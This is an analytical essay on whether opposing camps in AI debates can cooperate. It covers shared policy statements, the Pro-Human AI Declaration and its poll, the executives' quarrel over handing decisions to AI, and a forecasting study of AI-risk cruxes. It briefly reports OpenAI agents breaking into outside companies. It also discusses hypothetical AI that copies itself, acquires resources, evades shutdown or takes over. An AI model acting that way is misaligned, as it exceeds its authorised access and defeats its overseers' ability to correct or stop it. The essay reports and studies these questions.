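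| 2. Strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal | Whether anyone can build it that soon |
| 3. AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | How much benchmark scores reveal about real work |
| 4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before then | Whether fixing those failures takes five to ten years or much longer |
| 5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
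| 6. Alignment is unsolved | Whether other controls would work on superhuman AI |
| 7. Current AIs should not control critical systems | Whether later ones ever should |
| 8. Developers should be open about safety and accept independent audits | None stated |
| 9. Governments need the expertise to follow the industry | None stated |
| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | None stated |
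| 11. A secret burst of rapid AI progress would be dangerous | Whether AI that does AI research would cause such a burst |

Several of these points are easy to accept because they are such weak claims. Point 3, for example, rests on a judgement that AI could "possibly" reach that level by 2027 or 2028. None of the writers would have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight in 2029.

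The list also covers goals much less than forecasts and policies. The first five points are predictions, and points 7, 8, 9 and 11 are mostly about what companies and governments should do. Only point 10 comes close to describing a future that both groups would like. The article is therefore good evidence that people can support the same policies while expecting very different things. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improving AI will lead to superintelligence, but they can still support disclosure because they think it is useful either way.

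The two groups may want different outcomes on point 7. Its heading rules out letting AIs make important decisions, but the text beneath covers only current AIs, and the groups agree on the rule for those. In a footnote, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen add that it may make sense to hand important decisions to AIs one day, after rigorous proof that they are aligned or adequately controlled. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that controlling AI and deciding how to use it will remain work for humans, so the two groups could disagree about the rule later.

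### Has later progress upset the agreement?

Some of the shared forecasts already look wrong. Both groups expected that in early 2029 AIs would still be unable to discover new science independently. *Contra Scott on SURA*, a November 2026 essay by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, already mentions AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The writers would very likely have worded their forecast differently if they had expected that proof within about a year, though a defender could reply that mathematics needs no experiments or that humans still choose the problems.

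Both groups also thought that before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool that could not work by itself for long. The OpenAI agents that broke into outside companies in July 2026 make that harder to defend. Both groups thought AI research was unlikely to speed up "dramatically" before strong AGI, and it is less clear whether it has. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September and that each version directly accelerates work on the next. Neither statement gives the size of the acceleration.

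The agreement on dates was fragile from the start. When the article appeared, Kokotajlo's median estimate for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035, so all three could accept that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Seven months earlier, Kokotajlo could not have accepted that statement, because his median was 2028.

The policy points have held up better, and events have made one of them, point 11, more urgent. Both groups wanted information about new capabilities to flow quickly from companies to the public. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that in November 2026 more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that employees were asking whether some internal models could ever be released safely. The public learned of this from sources talking to a journalist, roughly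 the situation point 11 was meant to prevent.

All the writers already favoured outside scrutiny of AI companies, and none of them wanted AI development banned or freed from regulation. We can't tell from their agreement whether a wider range of people could agree.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In March 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the superintelligence petition of October 2025, sought agreement among a much wider range of people. Its coalition's members wrote a declaration over several workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it, according to *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026).

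*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) had 908 individual signatories and 313 organisations by December 2026. Supporters on the left included the American Federation of Teachers, Progressive Democrats of America and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. Those on the right included Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and the Institute for Family Studies. Religious supporters included the Congress of Christian Leaders and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, also signed. The range of supporters is more impressive than their number, because the published list of organisations repeats some names and includes many tiny businesses.

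The declaration has 33 principles under five themes: human control, concentration of power, human experience, liberty, and corporate responsibility. Its supporters want:

- a prohibition on superintelligence, on the same conditions as in the institute's petition
- an off-switch for powerful AI systems, and no systems that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously
- safety tests for chatbots before release, as for drugs, and labels on AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work
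- no legal personhood for AI
- legal liability for developers, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm

These demands are far more specific than a wish for AI to go well, but the supporters left open some questions on which left and right usually disagree. For example, they want the benefits of AI "shared broadly" but don't say whether through higher wages, taxes or public ownership. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the American trade union federation, endorsed the "spirit" of the principles in a separate statement, which also called work essential to human dignity and asked for stronger collective bargaining. Another supporter, the Project Liberty Institute, said the provisions on liability and competition need more detail.

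The AFL-CIO's institute also refuses to treat AI adoption as inevitable and wants workers to help decide when and how employers introduce it. That is hard to reconcile with the joint article's view that the spread of AI is generally good. Both sides could support auditing frontier developers, but they would probably disagree about a plan to put AI into schools and hospitals quickly.

The coalition also had powerful opponents. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported that major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House dismissed the institute's work as "doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China.

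### What the declaration's poll found

The organisers commissioned an online poll of 1,004 likely US voters on 19 and 20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. The pollsters weighted the sample by gender, race, education, age, 2024 vote and performance on attention checks. In the main question, described in the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), respondents chose between two visions.

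In Statement A, AI serves people without replacing them. Humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrations of power, children and relationships are protected, privacy rights are strong, and companies are accountable for harm. In Statement B, AI progress moves fast, governments avoid heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works. Eighty percent chose A, 10% chose B, and the rest were unsure. Among Kamala Harris voters, 89% chose A, as did 73% of Trump voters.

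The wording probably helped Statement A, which lists good results and mentions no drawbacks. Few people would vote against protecting children. Statement B describes a method but leaves out the results its supporters hope for, such as new medicines, higher incomes or a lead over China. Statement A also combines at least six ideas, so someone who cares about privacy but wants light regulation has to choose between them. The 80% may include many people who accept only part of the statement.

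Respondents also rated principles one at a time, and 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that people can develop it safely, while 9% disagreed. This avoids the problem of bundling, but people tend to agree with statements they are shown, and a ban that lasts only until something is safe sounds sensible to almost anyone. The result is also little evidence of how much voters would give up for a ban.

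A better test would randomly assign respondents to different versions of the question. One group could read that a ban might delay cures by ten years, another that a rival country might ignore the ban, and a third could read a description of the fast approach written by its supporters. If the 69% figure held in every version, that would be strong evidence. But wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 59 percentage points among Trump voters on the main question. Most voters in both parties probably want humans in charge, but we can't tell from the poll how they would choose if keeping control meant giving something up.

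### RAND's two prerequisites

RAND, an American research institution, also published a proposal in March 2026, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity needs two interdependent things to benefit from AI, whatever else people disagree about. One is an "ecosystem" in which humans live alongside AI and keep meaningful agency. The other is a global security architecture, meaning arrangements that keep competing powers stable enough for anyone to build that ecosystem.

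Predd and colleagues argue that the camps *should* have a common interest, because each needs the same conditions to get what it wants. Both someone who wants AI to develop quickly and someone who fears AI itself would lose the benefits in a war between great powers. The joint article, by contrast, records what its writers already believed, and the declaration records what people were willing to sign.

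Fudan University's *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026), a summary published in Shanghai three weeks later, describes the two camps as those who insist on rapid progress and those who see AI as an existential threat. Chinese interest in the paper is encouraging, since a security architecture without China would hardly be global. But accepting a prerequisite doesn't settle who should pay for it. A government can also want stability and still think the best way to get it is to be stronger than everyone else.

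"Meaningful agency" also needs a definition. In November 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies argued publicly about what humans should keep control of.

### Should people ever hand decisions to AI?

The quarrel grew out of a debate about "handover", the idea that humanity might entrust its future to a superintelligent AI. In October Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told an audience at Harvard that the industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share this view because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He published the lecture the next month as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), noting that it expressed his own views. If he is right, many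 people in the industry expect the same outcome but don't share it as a goal, because some of them dislike it.

According to the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), some Anthropic employees had come to believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

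Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei told *The New York Times* that in "life-critical, safety-critical ..." people would want to hand decisions to AI. In November 2024, while discussing research groups in which an AI might take the professor's place, he predicted that AIs would be "the leaders" and give humans orders. The remark sounds much more alarming without that context. He also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

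His rivals had already spoken against handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman said that if curing cancer meant losing all agency and control, it was "a terrible sales pitch".

Amodei responded on the day the Axios story appeared. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will, and wrote that AI must remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, quotes him as calling the first "a terrible idea". He said his view was mixed on letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and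 free will*, quotes him as saying that more autonomy for AI is clearly desirable in many such cases and would save many lives. But he accepted that some uses may need to slow or stop, either to protect jobs or to keep AI from building its successors too autonomously.

Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Suleyman, who signed the Pro-Human Declaration, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its story.

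The three main opponents, Altman, Amodei and Wang, are closer than the headlines suggest. Altman had called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and Wang also rejected it. Amodei used the same words about handing over government. All three run companies or divisions that build AI to do more and more human work. Part of the quarrel also came from the wording, because Mills's sources described handing over "some decision-making power", while the headline referred to "surrendering human free will". Amodei denied the headline, but his denial is consistent with much of what the sources described.

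A real disagreement remains, because many decisions are both tasks and acts of government. An AI that decides which patients get scarce organs is completing a task, but also deciding who lives. The Pro-Human Declaration offers a more useful distinction. Its signatories accept that humans may choose to delegate decisions, but they reject anything that irreversibly limits human agency. A city can take back control from self-driving cars that turn out to be dangerous, but nobody could take it back from an AI with permanent authority over everyone. We would probably learn more about each executive's goals by asking whether people can reverse a decision than by asking whether the executive supports "human control".

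Some critics don't accept Amodei's denial. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that readers can reasonably infer Amodei's support for handover from his writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. An Anthropic spokesperson had told Axios that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Public statements can't settle this, because every AI company has reasons to reassure voters and customers, and Anthropic had also gone public the week before.

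In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that most AI companies know handover is unwanted, but argues that they have no better plan for what happens once superintelligence exists. If so, a company could sincerely reject handover and still be heading for it.

### Do shared goals suffice for cooperation?

The optimistic argument has four premises:

1. The opposing camps want the same outcome.
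2. People who want the same outcome disagree only about facts and means.
3. They can settle those disagreements with evidence, or find measures that make sense whoever is right.
4. Once they agree on a measure, each of them will carry it out.

If all four premises are true, the camps can cooperate. The evidence is strongest for premise 3. Kokotajlo and Narayanan disagree about almost everything in the long term but still want the same audits. However, audits cost little compared with the harms either man fears, and such agreement is harder to find for measures that cost billions of dollars or delay progress by several years.

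Premise 1 is false if it covers everyone. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes people who would accept human extinction if something better replaced us, and quotes a writer who called humans an "intermediary step". Teslo doesn't think this view is common, so it need not prevent a broad consensus. Support for handing humanity's future over to AI is a more serious difficulty, because it comes partly from people who work hard to keep humanity alive. According to Teslo, the influential blogger Scott Alexander would rather let a fully aligned, godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's. Teslo considers such a future closer to dystopia, and it is unclear how most of humanity could consent to it.

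Premise 4 ignores competition. Two companies can want the same future and still race if each trusts only itself to bring it about. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (July 2026) reported that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had converged in writing on similar diagnoses and remedies, and described them as the three men racing hardest to build superhuman AI. Agreement about the danger can even encourage racing. Alexander wants to keep open a plan in which careful companies build powerful AI as early as they can and use their lead to make it safe before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin objects that this is functionally the same as openly nationalist plans to get ahead, because both assume that "we are the good guys".

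### Conflicts inside "a good outcome"

Premise 2 has the deepest problem, because people can agree on wanting "a good outcome" and still disagree about things evidence won't settle, such as who should hold power. In July 2026 Amodei called for mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help China build powerful open models. A day later Mark Zuckerberg of Meta presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against a future controlled by a handful of companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Both men could say they want to prevent tyranny, but Amodei's controls would leave fewer people with the most dangerous systems, while Zuckerberg's plan would give them to more people.

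People also disagree about who should benefit. An economist might welcome a future in which AI produces everything and everyone receives a generous income, but it might horrify a trade unionist who thinks dignity comes from work. Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that replacing people with machines is itself undemocratic, because nobody voted for it or would if asked. On that view, Amodei's promise of democratic oversight comes after the most important decision, whether to replace people at all, has been made.

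Opposed camps may also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, wrote in September that people there earnestly believe AI could kill all humans. The company continues to build it. Buterin says someone who learns this would naturally ask whether it is "some kind of death cult". Hubinger and his critics may give the same probability of disaster and want the same cures for disease, yet disagree about whether a private company may take that chance on behalf of everyone else. Someone with a dying child might reasonably accept more risk for faster medical progress than a healthy 25-year-old would.

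### Agreeing only on what to avoid

A defender of cooperation can reply that people need to agree only on which outcomes to prevent, not on what a good future looks like. The Pro-Human Declaration supports this reply. Nine of its 33 principles have headings that begin with "No", and Bannon and Nader could sign those without agreeing on what a good society is. The joint article also warns against an outcome, a secret burst of AI progress, and even Altman, Amodei and Wang agree that AI should not govern society.

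The reply works well for outcomes that nearly everyone regards as terrible, such as an AI starting a nuclear war. It works less well when people fear different things, because protecting against one danger can increase another. Restricting the best models to a few closely supervised companies makes it harder for terrorists to misuse them, but gives those companies more power. Making the models widely available limits the companies' power, but makes misuse easier. Amodei and Zuckerberg could therefore both oppose terrorism and tyranny and still disagree just as much about what to do.

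Cooperation should therefore be easiest on measures that reduce several of these dangers at once. Making developers disclose what their unreleased models can do would help both people who fear rogue AI and people who fear the companies. The joint article asks for more openness from developers, as do the declaration's supporters, although the two camps expect very different futures.

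## Working out which disagreements matter most

People who expect very different futures can support the same audits, so they can act together without settling every argument. A disagreement matters for action only if settling it would change what someone should do. Simple arithmetic helps identify these disagreements. The most detailed evidence on whether people can settle such disagreements comes from a 2023 study in which 22 people spent two months looking for the questions that divided them over AI.

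### A cost and risk calculation

Suppose that a policy would make an AI catastrophe less likely. It is worth its cost when

p × r × L > c

where p is the probability of the catastrophe, r is the share of that risk the policy removes, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and c is the cost of the policy. Take a concerned person who puts p at 20% and a sceptic who puts it at 0.12%. They agree that the policy would remove a tenth of the risk (r = 0.1) and that the loss would be 1,000, in the same units as the cost.

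The policy's benefit is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 20 for the concerned person and 0.0012 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 0.12 for the sceptic. Both should accept it if it costs 0.1 and refuse it if it costs 30. If it costs 5, only the concerned person should accept it. Only policies costing between 0.12 and 20 are in dispute, even though one estimate of the risk is 167 times the other.

The same formula gives a break-even probability of c ÷ (r × L), which is 5% for the policy that costs 5. Two people who put the risk at 6% and 60% should both support that policy. The smaller disagreement between someone at 4% and someone at 6% matters more, because only the person at 6% should support it.

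Real policies can also raise other risks. For example, restricting the best models to a few companies gives those companies more power. Suppose the policy adds one percentage point to the chance of a different disaster that would cost 500. The expected loss of 5 reduces the concerned person's benefit to 15 and the sceptic's to −4.88, so the sceptic should now refuse the policy even if it is free.

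People also disagree about r. A pessimist might put the risk at 20% but think that safety inspections would remove only 1/2000 of it. The inspections would be worth 0.1 to the pessimist, less than the sceptic's 0.12. Some of the most worried people may therefore reject a modest measure that a sceptic would accept. The loss and the cost also vary from person to person. Some people give more weight to future generations, and a developer that would lose revenue faces a higher cost than a member of the public.

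A single value of p also doesn't show how much a person knows. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* recommends that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is for and against an outcome. One person may say 5% after years of study, and another may say it as a guess. The formula treats them alike, but the second person has more reason to look for evidence before accepting or refusing an expensive policy.

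### Cruxes and the value of information

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger disagreement. Some answers would change that view a great deal but are very unlikely, so a good crux needs a reasonable chance of a large change. Value of information combines the size of the change with its probability.

In decision theory, the value of information is the expected gain from making a decision after learning an answer instead of before. Someone might put the risk of catastrophe at 25% and the chance that the answer to a certain question is yes at 20%. A yes would lower their estimate of the risk to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. With r and L as before, a policy costing 5 is worthwhile after either answer, so the answer is worth nothing for that decision. A policy costing 10 isn't worthwhile after a yes, and dropping it would save 3.8. The answer is then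 worth 0.2 × 3.8 = 0.76.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the report on the 2023 study, use the term differently. They measure how far an answer would move a person's belief, whether or not it would change a decision. U is their ultimate question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and C is a candidate crux:

Value of information = P(C) × D[P(U if C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U if not C), P(U)]

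D(a, b) = a × log(a ÷ b) + (1 − a) × log[(1 − a) ÷ (1 − b)]

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. The logarithms are to base 10. In one of the report's examples, Alice puts the risk at 20% and sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7%. The value of information is about 0.0045. That number is hard to interpret on its own, so Rosenberg and colleagues compare it with the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For Alice that would be 0.217, so resolving the crux would be 2.1% as informative as knowing the outcome.

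Learning the answer to a question may also leave a forecaster's estimate of the risk unchanged. Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the study's public code and data, includes a sceptic with the alias Eve, who put the risk at 3%. Eve thought there was a 15% chance of a certain set of serious cyberattacks by 2030, but would still put the risk at 3% if they happened.

The second measure, value of discrimination, estimates how far an answer would bring two people together. It starts with the gap between them:

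Gap = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

Value of discrimination = gap now − [q × gap if yes + (1 − q) × gap if no]

Here a and b are the two people's estimates of the risk, and q is a compromise between their estimates of the chance of a yes (the geometric mean of their odds). In the report's example, one person is 99% sure that AGI will arrive and puts the risk at 60% whether it does or not. The other gives AGI a 1% chance and puts the risk at 1%, which would become 60% with AGI and 0.4% without it. The gap between them is 1.28 now, and would fall to zero if AGI arrived or rise to 1.53 if it didn't. Since q is 50%, the expected gap is about 0.77, so learning the answer should remove about 40% of their disagreement.

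A question with a positive value is a convergent crux. If the value is negative, the question is a divergent crux, and the two people should expect to disagree more once they know the answer.

### From a tournament to an adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

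In a forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Critics suspected that participants hadn't engaged with each other enough, or that some of the experts knew too little about AI to explain the danger.

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with an adversarial collaboration, a study that people on opposite sides of a dispute design or carry out together. It chose 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament. It also recruited 11 concerned researchers whom it expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. They worked on AI safety or knew the subject well, and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

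The institute paid participants by the hour for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics read arguments for taking AI risk seriously and questioned experts from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Everyone debated on an online forum and, every two weeks, had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes.

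Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, then chose four for forecasts that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and the risk of existential catastrophe if it was. Catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse that left the world with fewer than a million people, or an economy smaller than $1 trillion a year, for a million years.

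### How little views moved

The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of those six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. So the gap between the medians narrowed by about five percentage points, but only partly because of the arguments.

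One sceptic changed their forecast for an unusual reason. During a call, they brought up whether events over the next seven years would change it. They put the chance at about 50% and thought any change would almost certainly be upwards. If you expect the evidence to raise your estimate, your estimate is already too low. The sceptic noticed this and raised theirs tenfold, though it was still a tiny fraction of 1%.

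Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the project in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), with a subtitle about exploring the "limits" of adversarial collaboration.

### The strongest cruxes

The table shows some of the questions. Each pair of figures gives the concerned group's median first and the sceptical group's second. The last column gives the share of disagreement that the answer should remove for the median pair of opponents. A minus sign means the disagreement should grow.

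| Question (by 2030 unless stated) | Chance of yes | Risk of catastrophe if yes | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group concludes that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 5.35% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% | 2.11% |
| The computing power needed for the best results in a major area of AI falls a hundredfold within a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 0.3% | 1.43% |
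| The median superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 0.57% |
| World output rises 15% above its previous peak in one year (by 2070) | 43% / 2% | 26% / 0.5% | −5.34% |
| The US adopts at least four of 12 proposed AI policies | 65% / 15% | 20% / 0.1% | −7.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | −10.33% |

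METR, then called ARC Evals, tests whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. Its question was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of opponents, counting the ten-minute and one-hour versions together. No other question was best for more than seven pairs.

For example, one participant, a sceptic with the alias Blake, put the risk at 0.2%, while another, with the alias Yael, put it at 22.9%. If METR found the three abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so they would be about 30 percentage points apart instead of 22.7. If METR didn't find them, Yael would go down to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. Both think METR probably won't find them, so they should expect to end up slightly closer.

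Rosenberg and colleagues apply the 5.35% to the gap in percentage points and say the gap would shrink by about 1.2 points. But the 5.35% comes from the logarithmic measure, and averaging the two possible gaps directly gives a reduction of about one point. With either figure, roughly 95% of the disagreement would remain after resolving the best question the participants found.

The expected convergence comes mostly from the concerned group becoming less worried if evaluators find nothing alarming by 2030. The sceptics would raise their median estimate tenfold if evaluators did find something alarming, but they consider that very unlikely. Some concerned participants would worry more after such a finding, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught the problem in time.

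Each group would learn most from people on its own side changing their minds. Among the questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and for the concerned group it was whether alignment researchers would become less worried. The median sceptic would ignore the alignment researchers completely. One sceptic, with the alias Gus, explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me". Participants probably thought that people they trusted would have a good reason for changing their minds, and weren't planning just to copy them.

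Several popular topics had no value of information for the median person in either group. They included whether the American economy would grow by an average of 4% a year, whether the US would require AI systems to be tested before release, and whether AI would become a more partisan issue.

Rapid growth of the world economy was more informative, especially for the concerned group, but participants disagreed about its implications. Ten thought it would indicate a higher risk, eight a lower one, and four saw no effect. Some argued that AI could produce such growth only if people had learned to control it. Others thought that AI capable of producing such growth could also do great harm.

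### Which cruxes would change a decision?

These measures rank questions by their effect on beliefs, so a highly ranked crux may still not change what someone should do. For example, the policy that costs 5 is worthwhile only for someone who puts the risk above 5%. None of the answers due by 2030 would raise the median sceptic's estimate above about 1.5%, and only one would lower the median concerned participant's estimate below 5%. That answer is that experts have found a convincing theoretical solution to the alignment problem, and both groups gave it a 5% chance. So almost nothing on the list would change the decision on that policy for a typical member of either group.

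The cruxes matter more for cheaper policies. If a policy costs 0.5, the median sceptic should refuse it today but accept it if METR finds the three abilities, because the benefit would rise to 1. That finding could take years, though, and may never come. Redesigning the policy to cost 0.1 would persuade the sceptic immediately. People trying to build a consensus may therefore do better to argue about how to make a safeguard cheap than about the probability of extinction.

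How much people disagree also depends on which catastrophe they are discussing. The median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 1% among sceptics and 32% among the concerned. On the same assumptions about r and L, a policy against that outcome would be worth 1 to the median sceptic instead of 0.12. Several sceptics didn't regard such numbers as a reason to relax, including Gus, who wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

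### Disagreements about the long run

Both groups expected AI to outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned participants 88%. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

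At one participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in typical human well-being below four out of ten.

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

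The figures are medians of separate answers, so they don't add up to 100%. The two groups put the chance of a bad outcome within a thousand years at 40% and 30%. The sceptics mostly think it will take longer. Some expected a long tail of tasks that AI couldn't do, as with self-driving cars, or thought that machines would need much better bodies before they could take control of physical resources. The median sceptic also gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% among the concerned.

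This is encouraging for anyone who wants the groups to cooperate, though perhaps less than it seems. A sceptic who expects the danger in 2300 can support alignment research now, but has little reason to accept an expensive slowdown this decade. The agreement over a thousand years also depends on combining very different outcomes. The two groups still gave estimates of 12% and 0.02% for the chance that AI deliberately causes human extinction before 2100.

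### Why didn't they converge?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations. The first is that the two sides didn't understand each other. In a final survey, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists were close to what the other group wrote for itself. The sceptics knew that alignment might be hard and that competition could make developers careless. The concerned participants knew that killing everyone would be difficult and that the theory had little direct evidence. So simple misunderstanding probably isn't the main cause. But someone can list an argument without thinking hard about whether it is true, and some participants complained that the other side misunderstood them.

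They also expected different things to happen by 2030, but the weak cruxes suggest that this second explanation accounts for little of the gap. Near-term events could still matter more than the questions about single events imply, because Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how participants would react if several surprising things happened together.

Different expectations about the long run explain more of the disagreement. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant area, how often AI systems would develop goals that lead them to kill everyone, how hard killing everyone would be, and how well society would respond.

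The fourth explanation was that different habits of reasoning lay behind these. The sceptics thought that humanity would die out only if many things went wrong, and that long chains of events rarely happen. The concerned participants thought humanity would need many things to go right to survive alongside a more intelligent species. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary.

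This difference helps explain why discussion had so little effect. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by Robert Aumann, which shows that perfectly rational people can't disagree if they start from the same probabilities, and if this, their rationality and their conclusions are all common knowledge between them. The two groups started from very different probabilities, so the theorem gives no reason to expect them to agree. They also got little new evidence during the eight weeks, apart from the news.

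Social ties, training and personality may also have played a part, and the study can't separate their effects from those of the arguments. It is also not unusual for opponents to keep most of their views. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects reported a change of belief on one side or the other, 24% reported none, and about 41% said it was complicated.

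### Limits of the study

The organisers chose 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so the results reveal little about the many researchers whose estimates lie in between. Open Philanthropy paid for the project and recommended participants, and its researchers would judge the answers to some of the questions. It may have picked unusually good representatives of the concerned view, but they were also people one funder knew and trusted.

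The rankings are fragile. Rosenberg and colleagues drew many random samples from each group to see how much the rankings depended on who happened to take part. The concerned group's top questions usually stayed near the top, but the sceptics' ranking was mostly noise below the first few places.

Some answers also changed when people spent longer on them. One question was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant would put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% if the answer turned out to be yes. In the one-hour version the figure was 17%, so a yes went from being alarming to being reassuring. The organisers had to drop 2% of the forecasts because they were logically inconsistent.

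Participants may also be poor judges of what will change their minds. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to have little effect on their estimates, yet three of them lowered them within weeks because of the political response to GPT-4. The cruxes people list may therefore differ from what would actually persuade them.

### How the forecasts have fared

AI experts and superforecasters have both tended to underestimate AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who collected predictions of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Both groups' predictions were too low at first. By the second year the AI experts had improved, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

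The 2022 tournament has produced similar results on AI, though not on every topic. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. Those 38 covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture, and the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across them.

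The experts predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters did, but still not well. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the experts had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from the superforecasters. In 2022, the superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

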